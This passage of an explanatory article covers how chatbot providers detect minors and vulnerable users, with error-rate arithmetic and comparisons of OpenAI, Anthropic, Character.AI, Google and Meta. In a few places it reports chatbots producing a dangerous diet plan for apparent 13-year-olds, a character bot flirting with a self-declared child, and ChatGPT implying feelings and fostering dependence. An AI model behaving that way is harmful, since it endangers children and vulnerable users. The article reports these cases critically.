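# Detecting vulnerable users at run time and the profiling paradox

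## What does it mean to detect a vulnerable user, and why would a chatbot try?

Vulnerable-user detection means trying to work out, while a person is using a chatbot, whether they are a child, in distress, or easier to harm or manipulate than most people for some other reason. Companies that run chatbots do this so they can apply stricter rules to the users who need them without applying them to everybody. Their evidence ranges from the birth date a user types at sign-up to the wording of a single message.

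Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message, asking how to get through a month on almost no food. One is a 15-year-old who wants to lose weight. The other is a 40-year-old nutritionist who wants to know what to expect for a new client already on such a diet. A good answer for the nutritionist would be detailed, but the same detail could seriously harm the 15-year-old. Nothing in the message shows which of them sent it, though the company running the chatbot also has any earlier messages in the conversation and some account data.

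*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) defines this formally. Let *q* be a message, *u* the sender's profile, and *r* a response that does what the message asks. The paper calls *q* harmful conditional on *u* when *r* is safe for the general population but poses a risk to someone with profile *u*. One of its examples, close to the case above, is a person asking how long someone can go without eating. Most people who ask this are curious, but the question is a warning sign if the person has anorexia. Under this definition, harm depends on both *r* and *u*, so a filter that reads only *q* and *r* cannot detect it unless the message reveals *u*.

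They then gave 18 language models a user profile in plain words, together with a message that was harmful for someone with that profile. On average, the models refused 18.6% of the time, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the time. Those models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The set-up still matters because the test supplied the profile, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use has to obtain it before it can act on it.

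The second step can fail by itself. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test in which its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, ChatGPT produced a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes. Another account gave evidence of the user's age through its date of birth and the line "I'm 50kg and a boy", but neither appeared to change ChatGPT's answers about alcohol, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Three invented teenagers are a small sample, and OpenAI has since introduced age prediction, its system for guessing which accounts belong to minors.

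### Lasting and passing vulnerability

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than most people to be harmed or manipulated by a system, because of a lasting trait such as age or a temporary state such as a crisis. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with lasting vulnerability, and have treated people as either vulnerable or not. In *Making Vulnerability*, a law-review note on online platforms, Tseng gives American examples: stricter rules on collecting data from children under 13, laws against elder abuse, and a defence in contract law for people with mental disabilities.

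Tseng prefers an account by the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as layers that a person can acquire and lose, to different degrees and in different settings. A label such as "minor" or "elderly" treats everyone in the group alike, and critics also complain that the list of vulnerable groups has grown to include nearly everyone.

Temporary vulnerability can be ordinary. In 2013 the marketing firm PHD published a study claiming that women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings. It advised advertisers to target them at that time, which it called one of their "prime vulnerability moments". Tseng describes public outrage at this, even though no statute treats women on Monday mornings as a protected group.

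The two kinds of vulnerability require different methods of detection. A 15-year-old will remain a minor for some time, so a company can check this once and keep the result for a while. A crisis may begin halfway through a conversation and be over the following week, so a check at sign-up would miss it, and a stored record would still mark the person as in crisis after it had passed. Companies therefore look for temporary states with a distress classifier, a model that scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm or another acute state.

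Either kind of detector produces a vulnerability flag, which marks a user or a conversation as vulnerable. A company may store the flag on the account, or use it for one reply and then discard it. The flag switches on a protective mode, which is a stricter set of rules, content limits and features. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a protective mode for accounts that seem to belong to minors. It reduces exposure to, among other things, content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes safeguards that guide the model to take extra care over body image and disordered eating, and to encourage teenagers to seek trusted support offline.

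With a correct flag, the two people asking about the diet would get different answers. But if Luna is right about layers, the flag is still crude, because age is only a proxy for what makes the diet advice dangerous. It puts a healthy 17-year-old athlete in the same mode as a 13-year-old just out of treatment for anorexia, and it does nothing for a 19-year-old with anorexia.

### A rule that depends on a hidden fact

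Developers often state their protections as rules of conduct, such as "do not exploit a user's vulnerability." Whether a reply breaks this rule can depend on who is reading it, which the developer cannot observe directly.

Under Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Claude should treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public unless it has other information. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be over 18. If there are strong signs that a user is a minor, Claude should weigh that likelihood and adjust its responses, even if the business deploying it has described the user as an adult. Claude should also avoid "unfounded assumptions about a user's age" based on indirect or inconclusive information. The document leaves Claude to judge which signs are strong and which are inconclusive. Some such line is unavoidable, and wherever it falls, Claude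 will treat some minors as adults.

A developer in this position can detect, ask or protect everyone.

Asking users about themselves is easy and transparent, but it works badly when they have a reason to lie, such as a 15-year-old who would lose their account by giving their real age. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, noted that Claude's age limit relied on users reporting their age.

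Adults with no reason to lie may still leave out facts that affect whether an answer is safe for them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had people with professional experience in health care and finance write profiles of clients at low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions on health and money, and another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable clients, adding the profile lowered the score for the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

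The researchers then added to the questions the personal facts that regular chatbot users had ranked as most likely to mention. With up to five of these facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but the scores with and without the profile still differed by about a point. Using the facts that professionals thought most relevant made no significant difference, largely because the two lists overlapped.

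This work is exploratory. Nobody checked the judging model's scores against those of human experts. The judge also had 14 facts about each client, while the chatbot had at most five, so part of the remaining gap is expected. The test covered only single messages, and a chatbot that asked a follow-up question might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will supply the missing profile unprompted.

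A chatbot that protects every user as if they were vulnerable doesn't need to detect who is. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gave this approach some support in *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* (2023), which concluded that most consumers, if not all, may now experience vulnerability. But if everyone got that protection, people like the nutritionist would get the same answer as the 15-year-old. Anthropic tells Claude that an unhelpful answer is never "trivially safe", and a developer who holds that view has a reason to detect vulnerable users.

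### Kinds of age assurance

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. These methods differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Kind | What establishes the age | What the user hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user's own word | A birth date or a ticked box |
| Age inference | A guess from behaviour, account data or conversation | Nothing beyond ordinary use |
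| Facial age estimation | A guess from an image of the face, without establishing identity | A selfie or short video |
| Age verification | An authoritative record | An identity document, or a credential derived from one |

The industry has not agreed on its terminology. The main attempt to standardise it is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the first part of the international standard 27566. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has approved an identical text. The standard covers age verification, age estimation and age inference, but does not recognise self-declaration as a method.

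It defines verification in the everyday way, as calculating age from a verified date or year of birth. Whoever makes the check must confirm that the document is genuine and current and belongs to the right person. The shop or website need not learn the birth date, because a digital wallet on a phone can send only a cryptographic proof that its holder is over 18.

The other two definitions depart from common usage. ISO/IEC defines estimation as analysing any biological or behavioural feature that varies with age, including faces, voices and patterns of email use. It defines inference as drawing a conclusion from *verified* information that indirectly implies an age, such as proof that someone holds a mortgage. Under the standard, a system that guesses age from the way someone uses a chatbot is therefore doing estimation. OpenAI calls its version age prediction, while Biometric Update's *For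 ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* calls the same system inference, as does the table above. A reader comparing two products has to check what each supplier means by these terms.

Two other terms in the standard matter for chatbots. *Binding* is the link between an age result and the correct person, and it fails when a parent passes the check and a child then uses the account. *Successive validation* means using several independent methods in sequence. For example, a company might first infer age from behaviour, then ask for stronger evidence only from users who dispute the result.

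### Counting a detector's mistakes

All of these methods make errors, as do distress classifiers. A false negative is a vulnerable user whom the detector misses, and a false positive is a user it wrongly flags as vulnerable. The standard's general definitions don't specify which answer counts as "positive", so it is worth checking how a supplier uses the term. In a gambling site's check for adulthood, a false positive could be a child who gets in, whereas in vulnerability detection it is an adult who loses access to something.

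Four quantities describe how a detector performs:

- Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of vulnerable users whom it flags.
- Specificity, *t*, is the share of other users whom it leaves alone.
- The base rate, π, is the share of all users, or of all conversations, that are in fact vulnerable.
- Positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged users who really are vulnerable.

The first two describe the detector on a given group of people, and the base rate describes the population it meets. PPV depends on all three. Among *N* users, π*N* are vulnerable, and the detector flags π*sN* of them. Of the remaining (1 − π)*N* users it wrongly flags a share of 1 − *t*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, *N* cancels out:

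PPV = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *t*))

If a chatbot has 1,000 users, 50 of them under 18, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of minors (its sensitivity) and 90% of adults (its specificity), it will flag 45 minors and 95 of the 950 adults. Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 32%, so about two-thirds of the people in the protective mode are adults.

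If 500 of the 1,000 users were minors, the same detector would flag 450 of them and 50 adults, so its PPV would be 90%. For a state that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, it would flag 9 of the 10 real cases among 10,000 conversations, along with 999 conversations without it, so its PPV would be below 1%.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. ISO/IEC define classification accuracy as the percentage of results that are correct. In the example with 50 minors, the detector scores 90%, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 95% even though it would protect no one.

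A detector with a low PPV can still be useful if a false flag does little harm. Adding a helpline number to a reply barely affects the 95 adults flagged by mistake, but locking features until they produce a passport affects them much more. Developers can usually reduce one type of error at the expense of the other by changing the score at which the detector raises a flag. OpenAI applies the safer experience when it is not confident of someone's age, so it misses fewer teenagers but restricts more adults.

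### The profiling paradox

Detecting vulnerable users is a form of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. To protect vulnerable people selectively, a company must first work out who they are. The profiling paradox is that the company, or anyone else who obtains the resulting profile, can also use it to work out who would be easiest to exploit. In the case of the two dieters, the flag that stops the chatbot from giving the 15-year-old a crash diet also records that she is probably a minor, and anyone who reads it alongside the conversation can see that she is unhappy with her weight.

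## How do chatbots work out a user's age, and what follows?

Suppose the 15-year-old who wants a crash diet gave an adult's birth date when she signed up. OpenAI's software may infer from how she uses ChatGPT that she is a minor and move her to a version for teenagers. If Anthropic finds out her age, she loses her Claude account. After November 2025, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, would have let her keep her account but ended her open-ended chats. The companies look for similar clues, so the bigger difference for users is what happens after they are flagged as minors, correctly or not.

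### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI announced its age predictor on 16 September 2025. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), explained the predictor as a response to a conflict between privacy, freedom for adults and safety for teenagers. He wrote that adults who ask ChatGPT for flirtatious talk, or for help with a story that depicts a suicide, should get it, but teenagers should not. To apply different rules to each group, OpenAI would estimate age from how people use ChatGPT. It might also ask for an identity document in some cases or countries. Altman called this a privacy compromise for adults but a "worthy tradeoff".

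Doubtful cases would get the teenage rules, and adults could prove their age afterwards, as OpenAI explained in *Building towards age prediction* (2025).

In effect, this is a decision to use a low threshold. Let *p* be the predictor's estimate of the chance that a user is a minor. Let *M* be the harm of giving a minor the adult version, and *A* the harm of giving an adult the teenage one. The teenage version does less harm on average when

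*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should restrict everyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18. An easy appeal for adults makes restricting them less harmful, which lowers the threshold further. OpenAI gave no figure for its threshold in either announcement.

The age predictor was still some months away. Until then, OpenAI said, parental controls would be the most reliable way for families to manage ChatGPT at home. Parents could link their account to their teenager's, set hours when the teenager could not use ChatGPT, and turn off features such as memory, but these controls would not help if the parents did not know the teenager had an account.

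### The signals

OpenAI began rolling out the predictor on its consumer plans on 20 January 2026. It named four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user talks about. The page lists these signals as examples, so there may be others.

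OpenAI planned to extend the system to the EU within weeks of the January launch, after dealing with regional requirements. Its help page now has separate instructions for Italy, so the system has evidently reached at least one EU country.

Each of these clues is weak by itself. Meta uses some of them on Instagram, and the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta, Google and TikTok are racing to guess your child's age* (2026) explains the reasoning behind times of day: someone offline during school hours is probably of school age. But a teacher is also offline then, and may well talk to ChatGPT about homework.

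A made-up example shows how a predictor could combine such clues. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor, so the odds are 1 to 9. Being offline in school hours is three times as common among minors as among adults, and talking about homework is four times as common. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 12 to 9, which is a 57% chance that the user is a minor. Now suppose the account also has an adult birth date, which is half as common among minors as among adults. The odds fall to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. A company would restrict this account if its threshold were 10%, but not if it were 50%.

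Real clues overlap, as they do for the teacher, so a predictor that treated them as independent would produce overconfident estimates. OpenAI says it is using the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy.

A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teenage version, but if a user gives an adult birth date, the predictor can override it.

ChatGPT may not move users to its teenage version often enough. Common Sense Media sent 982 prompts with signs of a teenage user from accounts registered to adults, and none of those accounts moved to the teenage version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Some of the prompts stated that the user was 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies. This suggests that the model writing the replies and the system setting the account's mode are at least partly separate.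 The test lasted one week, and a predictor that uses patterns over time may need longer. Still, the result seems inconsistent with a rule that users whose age is in doubt get the teenage version.

OpenAI applies that rule more simply to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It has no account history for them, and it gives them all the under-18 limits, according to Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots*. The nutritionist could therefore get those limits by forgetting to log in.

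### What the teenage version changes

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI relaunched its protective mode for minors as ChatGPT for Teens. The mode is ordinary ChatGPT with different rules and some extra features, and OpenAI turns it on automatically for accounts it believes belong to minors.

The content limits cover graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. They also cover material that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming, which matters most to the 15-year-old. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

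Other changes concern schoolwork. Study Mode takes a pupil through a problem with questions and hints. If a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to get out of an assignment, ChatGPT can remind them to use Study Mode, and either the teenager or a parent can set hours when it is on by default. Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks and warnings about uploading private images. OpenAI shows no advertising in these accounts.

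Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and manage some other settings, but they cannot read the conversations. They may get a notification in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI said in August that it was adding notifications about eating disorders. As Nield points out, a teenager can unlink the accounts, so this protection depends partly on the teenager's cooperation.

An adult misclassified as a minor gets all the restrictions meant for minors. ChatGPT might be reluctant to discuss a very restrictive diet with the nutritionist, or to finish an essay for an adult student. Both could still use it for most other things, so the harm *A* is fairly small.

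The benefit to a correctly classified teenager also depends on whether the features work, and some are easy to avoid. Common Sense Media's testers bypassed the study hours by deleting a short prefix from their message, and the quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. They saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both during very long conversations. They found that ChatGPT still used language suggesting that it had feelings and was always available.

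The testers found no meaningful difference in how a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's were treated. If that is right, OpenAI uses its age estimate only to answer one yes-or-no question.

### Changed predictions and appeals

OpenAI may move someone who has used the adult version of ChatGPT for months to the teenage version after updating its prediction of their age. The account stays active, and OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT inviting the user to verify their age. OpenAI can also move an account to the adult version if it decides that the user is an adult or if a verified birth date shows that they have turned 18.

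The age check at sign-up therefore becomes ongoing observation. This lets OpenAI catch a minor it missed at first, but each update may also misclassify an adult. Even if the risk from each update were small, the risk of at least one such error would grow with the number of updates.

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages for OpenAI. In January OpenAI described the appeal as fast and simple, and said it required a selfie. OpenAI now says on its help page that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both. If a user submits a document, Persona checks the birth date and whether the selfie matches the photo. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate but does not see the document or the selfie.

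If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teenage protections and stops running age prediction on the account. ISO/IEC call this approach successive validation. A selfie alone still gives only an estimate, though, and an adult who looks young might also need to provide a document.

Verifying their age is also how users avoid future predictions, but OpenAI does not offer this to every account. If a new prediction moves an adult into the teenage version, they can verify at any time. Other users have to check their settings to see whether they can verify, and a fault on phones has been showing the option to ineligible users. Anyone may write to OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction.

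Persona can correct the error only when an adult has been placed in the teenage version, because the adult has a reason to appeal. A 15-year-old in the adult version has no such reason, and unless she tells OpenAI her real age, she stays there until new evidence changes the predictor's estimate.

### The planned adult mode

OpenAI also needed a way to keep minors out of its planned "adult mode", and age prediction was the obvious one. Altman had written in September 2025 that adults should have as much freedom as possible, and in October he announced the mode, which would let ChatGPT produce erotica.

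The company planned to launch adult mode in December 2025 but missed the date. In March 2026 it postponed the launch again, saying it had higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

OpenAI also faced objections from inside the company. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, mentions advisers' warnings about unhealthy emotional attachment and suicide. It also attributes the delay to the risk that failed age checks would let millions of minors reach explicit content. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's reasons.

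Later in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. In the most recent account of the plan's status, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in September that there was still no launch date and that the usual restrictions applied to anyone asking for erotica.

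Adult mode would have made the age predictor's mistakes more harmful. A minor misclassified as an adult currently gets the standard version of ChatGPT, but with adult mode they could have gained access to erotica, so *M* would have been larger. *A* would also have been larger, because an adult misclassified as a minor would have lost access to more. It isn't obvious which way the best threshold would have moved, but a predictor that is accurate enough for adding safeguards may not be accurate enough for unlocking erotica.

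### Claude

Anthropic has no version of Claude for teenagers. It limits the Claude app to adults because it considers younger people at greater risk of harm from chatbot conversations.

Around the end of 2025, Anthropic said that a classifier flagged conversations for review if someone gave an age under 18, and that the company disabled the account if it confirmed that the user was a minor. It was also developing a second classifier to detect subtler signs of age. This one might catch the 15-year-old if she mentioned her year at school but not her age, though it might also catch a parent asking on a child's behalf.

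*Age assurance on Claude* describes Anthropic's current procedure. When Anthropic detects signs that a user may be under 18, it disables the account and emails the user a link to verify their age with Yoti, an age-checking company. The user can take a selfie for facial age estimation, photograph an identity document, or share proof from Yoti's app that they are over 18. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail, and reinstates the account after a pass. Anthropic does not list the signs that can trigger this check.

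If OpenAI mistakes the nutritionist for a teenager, the nutritionist can put up with the restrictions, but on Claude they would have to pass Yoti's age check or stop using the account. *A* is therefore larger on Claude, so if *M* were the same, Anthropic should want stronger evidence than OpenAI before acting on a flag, and should accept that it would miss more minors as a result. *M* may be larger on Claude too, since a missed minor is using a product intended only for adults.

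Anthropic's descriptions differ on how much evidence it wants before disabling an account. Under the earlier procedure, when users stated their age, the company carried out a review before disabling the account. The current page describes acting on signs that someone "may be" under 18, with proof coming afterwards. The review may still take place, but if it doesn't, the user now has to do more to correct a mistake.

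Correctly flagging a minor also has a downside. ChatGPT would answer the 15-year-old under its rules for teenagers, but Claude would not answer her, and she may put the same question to a chatbot with weaker protections. Anthropic has kept a minor off an adult product, but whether that makes her safer depends on what she uses instead.

This account-level check is separate from the guidance on age that Anthropic gives Claude. Under that guidance, Claude could in principle respond more carefully to a user who may be a teenager, even if there isn't yet enough evidence to justify disabling the account.

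### Character.AI

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters that they or other users have created, changed its age rules after young people had come to rely on it. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, including at least one connected with a teenager's suicide, the company said it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit in the weeks before the ban.

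The company did not remove minors from the platform. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Character.AI*, a guide for parents from Australia's online safety regulator. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one replacement, in which users choose how the characters and the plot develop. Minors could also read their old chats, as EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes.

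Before this, Character.AI relied on the birth dates that users typed in, and this check was unreliable. Its sign-up page was supposed to reject people under 16 in the European Economic Area, but when Italy's data-protection authority tested it in April 2025, someone who gave their age as 15 could still register, according to Cronaca Flegrea's *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*. The authority later fined the company €158,000 for this and other failings.

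Telling a chatbot character one's age did not always help either. Nolan describes a test by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in which a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein continued to flirt with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that, for the ban, Character.AI built its own age model and combined it with outside tools such as Persona. The model used login information, activity on the platform and signals from third parties, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. EMARKETER adds that the company also judged age by the type of character a user chose. OpenAI has no exact equivalent. Character choice could be quite informative on a service built around fiction, but an adult who enjoys stories set in a school might be mistaken for a minor.

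Adults whom the model classified correctly did not have to do anything. Those it classified as minors could appeal with a selfie, and Persona asked for an identity document only if the selfie failed. The rollout was gradual. In late November 2025 the checks were limited to the United States, PiunikaWeb reported, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said the app was working as before. Some American adults had never seen a check either, though this would also happen if the model had correctly classified them as adults.

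A false positive here was somewhere between those at the other two services in severity. A misclassified adult kept the account but lost the conversations that were the main reason to have one.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the people suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but raised two objections that better age detection would not answer. First, the company had not dealt with the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. This is a reason to withdraw access gradually, which the two-hour limit did to some extent, although only over a few weeks. Second, the features that encouraged dependence also affected adults, which is a reason to change the product for everyone.

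Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on 24 October in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Its age checks are therefore best read as a record of what the company did in late 2025, since users today may meet something different.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can use much more than a user's chatbot conversations to work out their age, because people also use the companies' other products. Google began estimating the ages of YouTube users in 2025, partly from the videos they had watched. Its chatbot, Gemini, follows the general rules for Google accounts. Children under 13 may use Gemini only through an account managed by an adult, who can turn the chatbot on or off.

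Google identifies other under-18s partly through age estimation, according to Nield, and gives them extra protections. Gemini should not take on a persona with them or encourage emotional dependence, and it limits conversations about alcohol, vaping and eating disorders. ChatGPT for Teens has similar protections. If Google applied its YouTube estimate to the whole account, the videos someone watched could affect how Gemini answered a question about dieting.

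Meta estimates an Instagram user's age from posts about birthdays or school, the posts the user likes or lingers over, who their friends are and when they log in. It also analyses photographs for clues such as height and bone structure, and says it does this without identifying the person. A user can prove their age with an identity document.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to improve these checks as part of an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states and several other jurisdictions, which had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook young people. It has a year to do so, using its own tools and other companies', and outside auditors will regularly examine the results. The settlement sets targets for how often Meta mistakes minors for adults. The Los Angeles Times calls these mistakes false positives, but for a detector of minors they are false negatives. When Meta removes a child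 under 13 from its platforms, it will also check the ages of the child's friends, so a flag on one account can lead to checks on people who have done nothing unusual.

These commitments concern social media accounts, and it is less clear how Meta applies the results to its chatbots. In October 2025 Meta was planning to let parents block some or all of its AI characters and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed with AI. The controls would cover Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app, starting in four countries in early 2026. Like OpenAI's parental controls, they would help only if a parent used them.

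| Provider | Signals | When age is uncertain | What an under-18 flag does | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Topics, times of use, account age, usage patterns, stated age | Teenage version, in principle; also when logged out | Switches on ChatGPT for Teens | Selfie, identity document or both, through Persona |
| Claude | Stated age and other signs of a minor | Proof of age required if there are signs of a minor | Disables the account | Selfie, identity document or Yoti app |
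| Character.AI (late 2025) | Login data, activity, choice of character, third-party signals | Unclear | Ends open-ended chat | Selfie, then identity document if the selfie fails |
| Gemini | Google account details and age estimation | Unclear | Adds limits on content and personas | Unclear |
| Meta (Instagram) | Posts, friends, activity, login times, photographs | Unclear | Removes the account if the user is under 13 | Identity document |

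## How often are age checks wrong, and for whom?

Only one error rate for a chatbot's age check seems to be public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age predictor had at times mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same 12% without the words "at times", so it is unclear whether this was the normal rate or a temporarily high one.

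This reporting does not show which users OpenAI tested, how it knew their real ages, what threshold it used, or how many adults it mistook for minors.

It is also unclear whether the 12% is a share of all minors or only of those who didn't give their real age, who are the only ones the predictor has to catch. Suppose half of the 100 million minors didn't give their real age. If the 12% is a share of those 50 million, OpenAI misses 6 million minors. If it is a share of all minors, OpenAI misses 12 million, which is 24% of the users the predictor is meant to catch.

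OpenAI does not seem to have given a newer figure. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the predictor can make mistakes, but the article gives no error rate. In Common Sense Media's test, none of the adult-registered accounts moved to the teenage version, which is a bad sign. But the test counted prompts typed by testers, so it doesn't provide an error rate for real teenagers.

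### A worked example

Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 900 million adult users, and its age predictor classifies 12% of the minors as adults and 5% of the adults as minors. The number of minors and the 12% come from the Journal's report. The other two figures are hypothetical.

The predictor would then leave 12 million minors in the adult version and move 88 million to the teenage one, along with 45 million adults. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the 133 million flagged users who are minors, would be about 66%, so a third of the people in ChatGPT for Teens would be adults. OpenAI could truthfully call the predictor 94% accurate, although it would be wrong about 57 million people.

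The result depends heavily on the invented 5%. If the predictor flagged 1% of adults, 9 million of them would be in the teenage version and the PPV would be 91%. If it flagged 15%, 135 million would be, more than the number of minors it caught, and the PPV would be 39%. The 12% figure is compatible with flagging 1%, 5% or 15% of adults.

The table shows how moving the threshold would change the example, assuming that the scores of minors and adults follow separate bell curves of the same width.

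| Minors missed | Adults flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million (25%) | 14 million (1.6%) | 84% |
| 12 million (12%) | 45 million (5%) | 66% |
| 6 million (6%) | 93 million (10%) | 50% |
| 3 million (3%) | 157 million (17%) | 38% |

The more minors an age check catches, the more adults it puts in the teenage version for each additional minor caught. Reducing the number of missed minors from 12 million to 6 million puts another 48 million adults in the teenage version, or eight per additional minor caught. Reducing it from 6 million to 3 million adds about 21 adults per additional minor.

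If OpenAI was already giving doubtful cases the teenage version when the predictor missed 12% of minors, it may well have been flagging more than 5% of adults.

### Estimating age from a face

Chatbot companies use selfie age checks mainly when a user appeals being flagged as a minor. An error at that stage can keep an adult restricted or locked out, or clear a minor who was correctly flagged.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs a continuing test of software that estimates age from photographs. Developers can submit a new algorithm every four months, so the rankings change often. The usual measure is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between people's estimated and real ages. In 2014 the most accurate algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on a database of 6 million images.

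NIST tested age estimation again in 2024, this time with six algorithms. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that their errors ranged from about 2.5 to 5.2 years in the tests on child safety online, which focus on ages 13 to 16. By October of that year, a newer algorithm from Yoti, the company that now checks ages for Anthropic, had the lowest error for this group, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. It still placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the right age band, and it wrongly placed 8% of 8- to 12-year-olds in that same band.

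These figures may overstate the error for a selfie taken on a phone. NIST uses images such as visa photographs, mugshots and border-crossing pictures, many of them only about 300 pixels across. *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, compares an error of 2.67 years for 13- to 17-year-olds on NIST's images with the 1.1 years Yoti reports on larger ones. Yoti has an interest in reporting a low error, but Rescorla notes that independent testing in Australia came closer to Yoti's result than to NIST's. NIST now also reports how the error varies with the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

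The Australian testing was part of a government-funded trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports the results on faces. Thirteen suppliers took part in the face tests, which used about 28,000 images, mostly of school pupils. The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

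The trial's headline finding was that age estimation works and that companies are already using it effectively. Its detailed results are less reassuring. They show how often six systems made the wrong decision about whether someone was at least 16:

| Real age | Wrong decisions at a 16+ gate |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% let in |
| 13 | 38% let in |
| 14 | 59% let in |
| 15 | 73% let in |
| 16 | 14% turned away |
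| 17 | 9% turned away |
| 18 | 2% turned away |
| 19 | 6% turned away |
| 20 | 4% turned away |
| 21 and over | 1% turned away |

The systems let in almost three-quarters of 15-year-olds but turned away only a seventh of 16-year-olds, so they must have been overestimating many teenagers' ages. The real average was worse, because the trial excluded two consistently poor systems from this table.

The trial's report also contradicts itself about younger children. Its discussion of margins describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" by a 13+ gate, but its results for seven systems show that 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds got through.

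The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, has complained that the trial had only one peer reviewer, appointed by the trial team. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the headline finding, but less reason to doubt the table, because its results reflect poorly on the suppliers.

The headline and the table can both be right if companies don't set the cutoff at the legal age. The trial recommends a buffer, a range around the legal age in which the company asks for other evidence. In its example for an 18+ service, the company accepts people who look at least 21, rejects those who look under 15, and checks everyone in between further.

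### Why errors gather around the 18th birthday

A two-year error in an age estimate can misclassify a 17-year-old but does no harm to a 40-year-old.
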